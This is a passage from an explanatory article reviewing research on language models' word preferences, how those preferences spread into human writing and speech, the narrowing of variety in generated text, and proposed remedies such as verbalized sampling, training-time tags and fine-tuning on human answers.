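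| First half of | .com pages with signs of AI | AI-favoured words per 10,000 | Em dashes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6% | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 5.5% | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 26.0 | 11.2 |

Use of the favoured words had doubled by early 2024 and then barely changed, although the share of pages with signs of AI kept growing. Newer models' weaker bias towards these words would explain that, but the Pew study did not test it. By contrast, nearly all of the increase in em dashes came after 2024. The list also includes everyday words such as *key* and *significant*, which people often use when writing without AI.

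GPT-4.1-mini overused verbs meaning *emphasize*, *stress* or *highlight* in 24 of the 34 languages tested in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026). Juzek gave the model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared the start of each continuation with the start of the real second half. In English, *emphasize* appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. Juzek sampled at a temperature of zero, which exaggerates any preference. Raising the temperature as far as 0.7 hardly changed the ranking of words, but the size of the gap at a temperature of 1 is unknown.

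Juzek then checked whether real news had changed. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common on average, and 25.5% more common in English, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. But the overused words became rarer in eight languages, including Persian, where their frequency fell by a third. The data don't identify the source of each sentence, so a change in the mix of news sites could have affected the results. The data also don't show whether a model wrote the sentences or journalists had picked up the words.

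The change affects a limited part of the vocabulary of scientific papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 14,484 common English words and finds that slightly over a thousand were affected. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports significant changes in 13% of about 72,000 words, but some of those changes reflect new research topics.

### Texts that resemble one another

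*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) used over 880,000 texts to measure more directly whether people's writing is becoming more alike, which counts of favourite words don't show.

The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as the proportion of different words and the number of words that appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. If two texts score 0.40 and 0.60, the mean is 0.50 and the variance is 0.01. If a model's revisions bring the scores to 0.43 and 0.57, the variance falls to 0.0049, about half.

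After ChatGPT's release, the average of the complexity measures rose while their variance between texts fell. Models may be enriching the vocabulary of each text they revise while also making the texts more alike.

The fall appeared in Reddit stories, articles on a local news site and abstracts of computer science papers. The evidence about its cause is mixed. The abstracts had been growing more alike before ChatGPT, and only the news articles showed an abrupt drop at its release. The researchers also used a Granger causality test, which can show that earlier AI use helps to predict later variance but not that it causes it. AI use did help to predict variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of AI use, although the data extend only 24 months past ChatGPT's release.

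Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment is more convincing because it compares the same texts before and after a model revised them. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revised 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. The researchers summarise the result as a significant reduction in variance of 21% to 50%. Halving the variance shrinks the typical distance from the mean by about 30%, so plenty of variety remained.

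That range leaves out some of the results for the two main prompts. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, and one of the significant reductions was only 18%. When Llama corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. All three models are now old, and GPT-5's weaker word preferences are a reason to repeat the experiment with current models.

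Sourati and colleagues also tested whether revision hides an author's traits. They trained software to guess these traits from original texts, such as student essays and speeches in the US Congress, then applied it to revised versions. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.06 on average. For political party it dropped from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. For age group it dropped from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected by chance. The software's errors leaned toward classifying authors as Democrats, men and older people.

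The software was trained only on unrevised texts, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar style of the revised texts. Training it on revised texts too would show how much information about the writers had actually disappeared.

Emotional words carried some of that information. Men and women differed in their use of negative emotion words by 0.25 standard deviations in the originals and 0.09 in the revisions, where the difference was no longer significant. But the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained. Some links the researchers describe as weakened hardly changed. For instance, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

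### Elara and Elias

Names in fiction are an extreme case of models making the same choice. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages under several sets of instructions. Without special instructions, a model gave its most common name to about 21% of its named characters on average. In English, 18% of these characters were called Elara.

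To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

probability = sum of c × (c − 1) for every name / [N × (N − 1)]

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the probability is (3 × 2) / (10 × 9) ≈ 6.7%. The models' average was 7.3%.

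The models don't simply pick the most common real names. The researchers compared the five most common generated names in each language with the top five in an official register, and the only overlap was Leo in French. Leo made up 16.6% of the French characters but only 0.7% of births. However, novelists don't name characters in proportion to births either, so a count of names in published fiction would be a fairer human baseline.

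Four of the five models that Blumer and colleagues studied strongly favoured first names that begin with a vowel. Elara and Elias would fit that pattern, but Tiber does not. Tiber was the second most common name in English, and almost every use came from versions of one model, Gemma 3. A habit can also come from a small part of the training data, as with *serendipity*. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research that traced one model's tendency to write stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories used in post-training.

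Telling models to avoid their 20 favourite names reduced repetition but also produced new favourites. Gemma, for example, replaced Tiber with Hemlock. The share of English characters with names found in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. Another method had the model write the story with blanks for the names and propose five sets of names with probabilities, from which software drew one set at random. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.8%. The models could evidently produce many other names, but rarely did so when writing in their usual way.

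### From the page to speech

Writing that contains *delve* may have been pasted from a chatbot, so unscripted speech is better evidence that a person has adopted the word. Yakura and colleagues therefore transcribed podcasts and used software to select episodes with spontaneous conversation between at least two speakers. This left 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours of audio.

The researchers had to estimate how often people would have said *delve* if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a **synthetic control**, a weighted blend of other words whose use had closely followed that of *delve* during the six years before ChatGPT. They chose words that the GPT models neither favoured nor avoided, and left out those closest in meaning to *delve*, since people might have swapped one for the other. If the blend predicts that *delve* will appear in 0.50% of episodes and it appears in 0.72%,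 its use is 44% above the estimate.

In science and technology podcasts, that was the actual excess between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The excess was about 30% in education and business, though only the business result was statistically significant. Sports podcasts showed no rise. To check that the method would not find such a jump for just any word, the researchers repeated it with 100 of the comparison words. None departed from its own control as sharply as *delve*.

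The pattern extended to most of the other words that GPT models favour. Of the 36 they favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly. The other 8, including *underscore*, fell, 2 of them clearly. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out in earlier months, they found no comparable acceleration.

This is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT's release changed how people on podcasts talk, because another cause would have had to affect the same words at the same time. This reasoning assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words. The evidence also doesn't show whether a speaker picked up *delve* from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot helped to write, or from another podcaster.

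Use of *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* stayed elevated, but use of *delve* peaked around mid-2024. Over the last six months of data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. By then *delve* was notorious as a chatbot word, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it.

### Learning a word from a chatbot

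An experiment in the same paper isolates one of those routes. Its 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of two synonyms for each of nine things, such as *mug* or *cup*, *fix* or *repair*, and *glossy* or *shiny*. After each of 12 rounds, the participants described the correct picture aloud.

Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. When asked directly which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

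Random assignment makes the causal conclusion much more secure here than in the podcasts. If people had preferred *mug* all along, those who heard *cup* would have preferred *mug* too. The conversation therefore changed which word they used, at least for a few minutes.

How far this effect extends is less clear. The participants had spoken many of the chatbot's words during the game, and saying a word may affect later word choice more than reading it does. Some may have treated the words as part of the game's conventions, which could explain why the effect was weaker when participants stated a preference. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, although Yakura and colleagues say the effect is similar in size to those found in conversations between people. No one tested whether the effect lasted a week.

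### Which human bias is at work?

None of these studies establishes why models favour certain words. The lists seem at first to contradict the frequency effect, because *meticulous* and *intricate* are neither short nor especially common, while the words that became rarer in scientific writing include *good* and *happen*.

But researchers compile the lists by odds ratio, which makes rare words stand out. Suppose a model raises the share of texts that contain *important* from 40% to 60%. The odds ratio is only 1.5 / 0.67 ≈ 2.25, far below the 380 for *delve*, even though the model has added *important* to 200 of every 1,000 texts. A ranking by odds ratio therefore can't show whether a model prefers common words overall.

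Emotion may also influence word choice. *Vibrant*, *valuable* and *enhance* are all pleasant words, and models often make a text more positive when they revise it. Raters may also take these words as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, a researcher could combine the log-odds ratios that Yakura and colleagues calculated for thousands of words with published figures for frequency, length, concreteness, valence and arousal. This would show which properties predict a model's preference when the others are held constant. Comparing only synonyms would also remove most differences in meaning.

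There is a better case that a familiar human tendency affects the people who pick up these words. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure makes the words more familiar, easier to process and so more acceptable, citing Zajonc's work on mere exposure. Yakura and colleagues also argue that repetition strengthens a word in memory and makes it easier to recall. Their experiment fits both accounts, but they did not vary how many times people met a word or measure how easy it felt to process. Zajonc's design would test the idea properly.

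### Could the preferences feed on themselves?

If models influence what people write and say, and later models train on the result, a preference could grow with each generation of models. Sourati and colleagues expect this to happen and say it will progressively reduce variety, but they did not measure it.

A simple calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Let h be the rate at which people use a word, a the share of training text that models wrote, and k the factor by which post-training raises the word's rate above that of the base model. Then

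next base model's rate = (1 − a) × h + a × k × current base model's rate

Suppose people and the first base model both use a word once per million words, and models write a share a = 10% of the training text for each later base model. Suppose also that those models use the word k times as often as the base model they were built from. If k is 5, the next base model's rate is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per million, and later ones level off at 1.8. If k is 20, the rate rises to 2.9, then 6.7, then 14.3, and keeps climbing. The rate levels off only if a × k is less than 1.

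These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that post-training multiplies the rate by the same factor every time. Developers could instead notice the habit and train it away. The formula also keeps people's own usage, h, constant, but the podcasts suggest that it can rise and later fall.

Researchers have measured several steps in this process separately. The Pew study found apparently AI-written text on a growing share of web pages, and the experiment with synonyms showed that people can pick up words from a chatbot. According to *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), an earlier experiment found that models lost variety in words, grammar and meaning when researchers trained them repeatedly on synthetic text. The paper leaves open whether this loss affects how communities use language.

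Real training data also differs from the data in those experiments because it mixes old and new text and developers filter it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) cites research in which models stayed stable when real data kept accumulating, or when someone verified or corrected the synthetic text. Yakura and colleagues reply that if people are absorbing the models' words, human language can no longer keep models stable as an independent source, but they have not shown that this makes later models less varied.

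No study described here follows a word through the whole loop, in which people pick it up from a model, it enters new training text, and a later model uses it more often. *Delve* spread from models to people, but later models used it less.

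## Should generated text be brought closer to human word choice?

If a model keeps calling its characters Elara, an obvious remedy is to make it choose words more as people do. That could mean writing the word most people would write, varying its words as much as people do, or writing the words readers find easiest, and these aims can conflict.

Suppose 100 doctors writing to patients complete the sentence "The X-ray shows a … in your wrist", 70 with *fracture* and 30 with *break*, and that patients understand *break* more quickly. A model that matches the typical choice always writes *fracture*. A model that matches the spread of choices writes *fracture* in 70% of its letters and *break* in the rest. A model optimized for easy reading always writes *break*, although most doctors write *fracture*.

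The choice of test can unintentionally favour one of these aims. If researchers count how often a model agrees with a randomly chosen doctor, the model that always writes *fracture* scores 70%, while the model that reproduces the doctors' 70/30 split scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. An ordinary accuracy test therefore rewards narrow word choice.

### Easier words, but fewer of them

One reason to match human word choice is that familiar words should take less effort to read. The closest evidence comes from Schepens, Woloszyn and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Useful Linguistic Corpora?* They gave GPT-3.5 the titles of 500 German children's books and asked it to write 20 texts for each, about 6.3 million words in total. They then counted how often each word appeared in these texts and in childLex, a collection of 9.9 million words from the real books.

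The researchers checked which counts better predicted how quickly German children recognised 1,152 words in a lexical decision task. They controlled for each word's length, its similarity to other words and the age at which people learn it. The counts from GPT-3.5's stories did slightly better for children in grades 1 to 4. For second graders, the statistical model explained 67.8% of the variation in recognition times with the story counts and 67.2% with the book counts. Counts from film and television subtitles worked best for sixth graders, and counts from books and newspapers worked best for adults.

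GPT-3.5's stories did this with a much poorer vocabulary of 46,409 different word forms, compared with 182,454 in the books. The book collection was larger, but at the same size it would still have had more than twice as many word forms as the stories. The poorer vocabulary may explain the better fit. Young children don't know many of the rare words in their books, so a collection without those words may be closer to what they know. Across childLex and nine collections by various models, a richer vocabulary went with a worse fit (correlation −0.69).

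The result also depends on the model. A later version of GPT-3.5, with the same prompt and temperature, produced word counts that fitted clearly worse than the first version's but still better than the books'. The counts from one of DeepSeek-V3's two collections fitted worse than the books'.

Schepens and colleagues did not have children read the stories, so the experiment doesn't show that children find them easier. Some of the stories' wording is also odd. *Namens* ("by the name of") appeared 1,414 times per million words in GPT-3.5's stories and 31 times in the books, possibly because the model carried over an English phrase such as "a boy named". Text that suits children's current vocabulary may also do little to enlarge it, and authors may include unfamiliar words partly to teach those words. Schepens and colleagues conclude that generated text cannot replace human text, particularly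 in schools.

Another reason to match people is that researchers increasingly use models as stand-ins for human participants. These researchers need the spread of human answers, not just the most common one. Studies cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that simulated survey respondents can reproduce averages while losing much of the variation between individuals. A good stand-in would also need to reproduce people's mistakes. For example, students believed slightly more trivia claims when the name beside the claim was easy to pronounce, so simulated students should too.

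### Whose choices should a model copy?

The case for copying human word preferences is much weaker for models that check facts than for models that write. A model that writes *begin* because people do harms nobody, but a model judge that trusts Andrian Babeshko more than Yevgeny Dherzhinsky because his name is easier to pronounce has copied a human mistake. Even in writing, if people tend to believe what they find easy to read, a model that always chooses the easiest words may make its false statements more convincing as well as its true ones.

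Developers also need to know what people prefer, and they mostly rely on ratings to find out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings don't express genuine preferences. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive.

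People sometimes give different scores when they rate the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs of repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of scores for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The PluriHarms figures come from only three pairs of requests, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

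Carelessness could explain some of this, although the researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Averaging many ratings may not solve the problem, because the errors don't seem to be random. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

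That doesn't show the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives nearly every request 100 will look very consistent, which could by itself produce a link between consistency and high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

None of these ratings concerned word choice, but the problem could easily be worse there. Many people probably have no opinion on whether an abstract should say *underscore* or *highlight*, but a rater who has to choose will still pick one. A developer could check for a real preference by showing raters the same two sentences again a week later, in the opposite order. If someone chose *highlight* three times out of four, that would be a weak preference, and training on it would be defensible. If the choices showed no consistency, there would be no preference to learn.

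Even stable preferences may come from people other than the reader. In the X-ray example, doctors write *fracture*, raters may think *fracture* sounds more expert, and patients find *break* easier, so a model can't match all three groups. The patient's understanding seems most important in a letter to a patient, but ordinary preference training measures only what raters choose.

### Asking for several answers at once

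Most proposed remedies aim to restore variety. The simplest, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt:

1. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities".
2. The model writes five jokes and a number beside each one.
3. The user keeps all five, or software picks one at random, either with equal chances or according to the numbers.
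4. For more unusual answers, the user can ask only for jokes with a probability below, say, 0.01.

The idea is that a narrowed model has one most likely answer to each request. When asked for one coffee joke, it may tell the same one every time, that the coffee filed a police report because it "got mugged". When asked for five jokes and their probabilities, its most likely answer is a set of different jokes. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, so they need not match the ones it uses to choose tokens.

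*Verbalized Sampling* reports tests of the method on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how much answers to the same request differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

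Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. But more than half of the gain in every case, and almost nine tenths for jokes, came just from asking for a list. People who compared pairs of jokes also rated their variety about the same, at 2.93 out of 4 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

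A later test found even less benefit from the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list every answer they could think of, with or without probabilities. A reward model scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers calculated

coverage = total quality of the different answers / highest possible total for that number of answers

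Suppose a model gives four answers, two of which mean the same thing, and the three different answers score 8, 6 and 4. Its coverage is 18/40 = 45%.

For open-ended requests such as "Tell me a funny joke", 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 11.0% when it gave plain lists and 8.7% when it added probabilities. The figures for Llama were 10.0% and 9.2%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, Llama did slightly better with probabilities, but GPT-4o did worse. The two papers may not contradict each other, since one asked for five answers at a time and the other for as many as possible. Together they suggest that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities.

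Asking a model for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. In a test of 18 open models on requests from real users, Liu and colleagues found that a model picked at random gave 13.7 different answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when asked for lists. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers further down a list tended to be worse.

Five jokes on different subjects can all use the same favourite words, so more varied jokes don't imply more human word choice. One experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* did compare models with people, using real conversations in which a persuader asked someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. Models played the person being asked. With verbalized sampling, their donations and the variety of their replies came closer to people's, but the replies were still harder to read, according to a formula that combines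 sentence length with syllables per word. The difference may come from long sentences as much as from difficult words.

### Why raising the temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature also makes a model's choices more varied, but it does so without separating good rare words from bad ones. Suppose a model gives its most likely word a probability of 90%. Ten good alternatives share 9% equally, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

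| Temperature | Favourite word | Ten good alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Raising the temperature makes the most likely word less probable, but most of the probability it loses goes to nonsensical words because they far outnumber the good alternatives. At a temperature of 2, the good alternatives have a smaller share of the probability than they started with.

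These numbers are invented, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in 14 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The damage grows with the length of the text. If each token has a 99% chance of making sense, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no bad tokens (0.99²⁰⁰).

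Software usually limits this damage by discarding unlikely tokens before it draws one. That works only if the good tokens all rank above the bad ones. The researchers tested this by trying many possible next tokens in unfinished texts, letting the model complete each version, and using a model to judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a cut-off loose enough to keep the good tokens also let in bad ones.

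The researchers then restricted only the first two tokens of each text to ones the judge had approved. This scored 0.40 for variety in meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off. The models evidently had good alternatives that normal sampling rarely reached. A judge biased against unusual wording could exaggerate the problem by rejecting good rare words, although the researchers checked its judgments against people's.

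Even a perfect filter would not make a model choose words as people do. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, so their ideal model would use each one equally often. But nearly half of people answer *beach* with *sand*, and a model that gave *sand*, *towel* and *Normandy* equally often would be more varied than people but no more like them. In the word-association tests, none of the three models showed both human variety and human typicality at any temperature.

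### Changing the training

Another approach is to prevent the narrowing during post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) did this by separating what a text is about from how the model writes it. They had a language model label pretraining passages with short tags for features such as topic, place and characters. New models then learned to write the tags before each passage. The example answers used in post-training also had tags, but the researchers stopped the models from learning which tags to choose. A finished model therefore chooses tags much as it did after pretraining, then writes an answer to fit them.

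When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", an ordinary model wrote about a young girl named Alice. A model with tags chose Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then wrote a story to match. The researchers measured variety in features like location, genre and the main character's name. Their largest model scored 8.56 as a base model, 6.88 after ordinary training on example answers, and 8.30 with the tags. The tags restored about 85% of the lost variety, with almost no change in average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

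The method has to begin with pretraining, because adding tags only during post-training helped much less. A developer therefore can't use the method to repair an existing model. The largest model tested had only 2.5 billion parameters, and the post-training used example answers but no ratings.

The method also restores varied content rather than human wording. The tags preserve the base model's choice of subject, but post-training can still change the style. A model could set its stories in many different cities and still write *underscore* in all of them. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags should describe whatever the model ought to vary, so tags for plain or formal style might preserve some variety in wording. They did not test this.

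Fine-tuning on answers from people is the remedy that aims most directly at human choices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability that two independent answers match, then divides the model's figure by people's. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. For the 70 doctors who write *fracture* and the 30 who write *break*, the human figure is 0.58, which gives these results:

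| What the model writes | Chance that two answers match | Ratio to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Always *fracture* | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| *Fracture* 50%, *break* 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| *Fracture* 70%, *break* 30% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| *Fracture* 30%, *break* 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The last two models get the same perfect score, although one reverses the doctors' preference, because the score measures only how varied the words are.

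The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. In a separate test on computer programs, two models started out too narrow and two too varied, and fine-tuning on human-written programs moved all four closer to the human level.

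The paper also proves that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL distance between people's answers and the model's. If that distance is 0.01, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely reproduces people's choices must therefore have roughly the right variety, though the table shows that a model can have the right variety without reproducing those choices. Fine-tuning has an advantage over the other remedies here because the model learns from people's actual choices.

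These experiments used survey answers and programs, not free choices between words. Researchers could run a more direct test with the Small World of Words by fine-tuning a model on people's answers to some of the cues and checking whether its answers to the others matched people's in variety and content. Longer texts would be harder to test because few collections contain many people's versions of the same letter. Even a model that learned perfectly from the doctors' letters would still write *fracture* to most patients.
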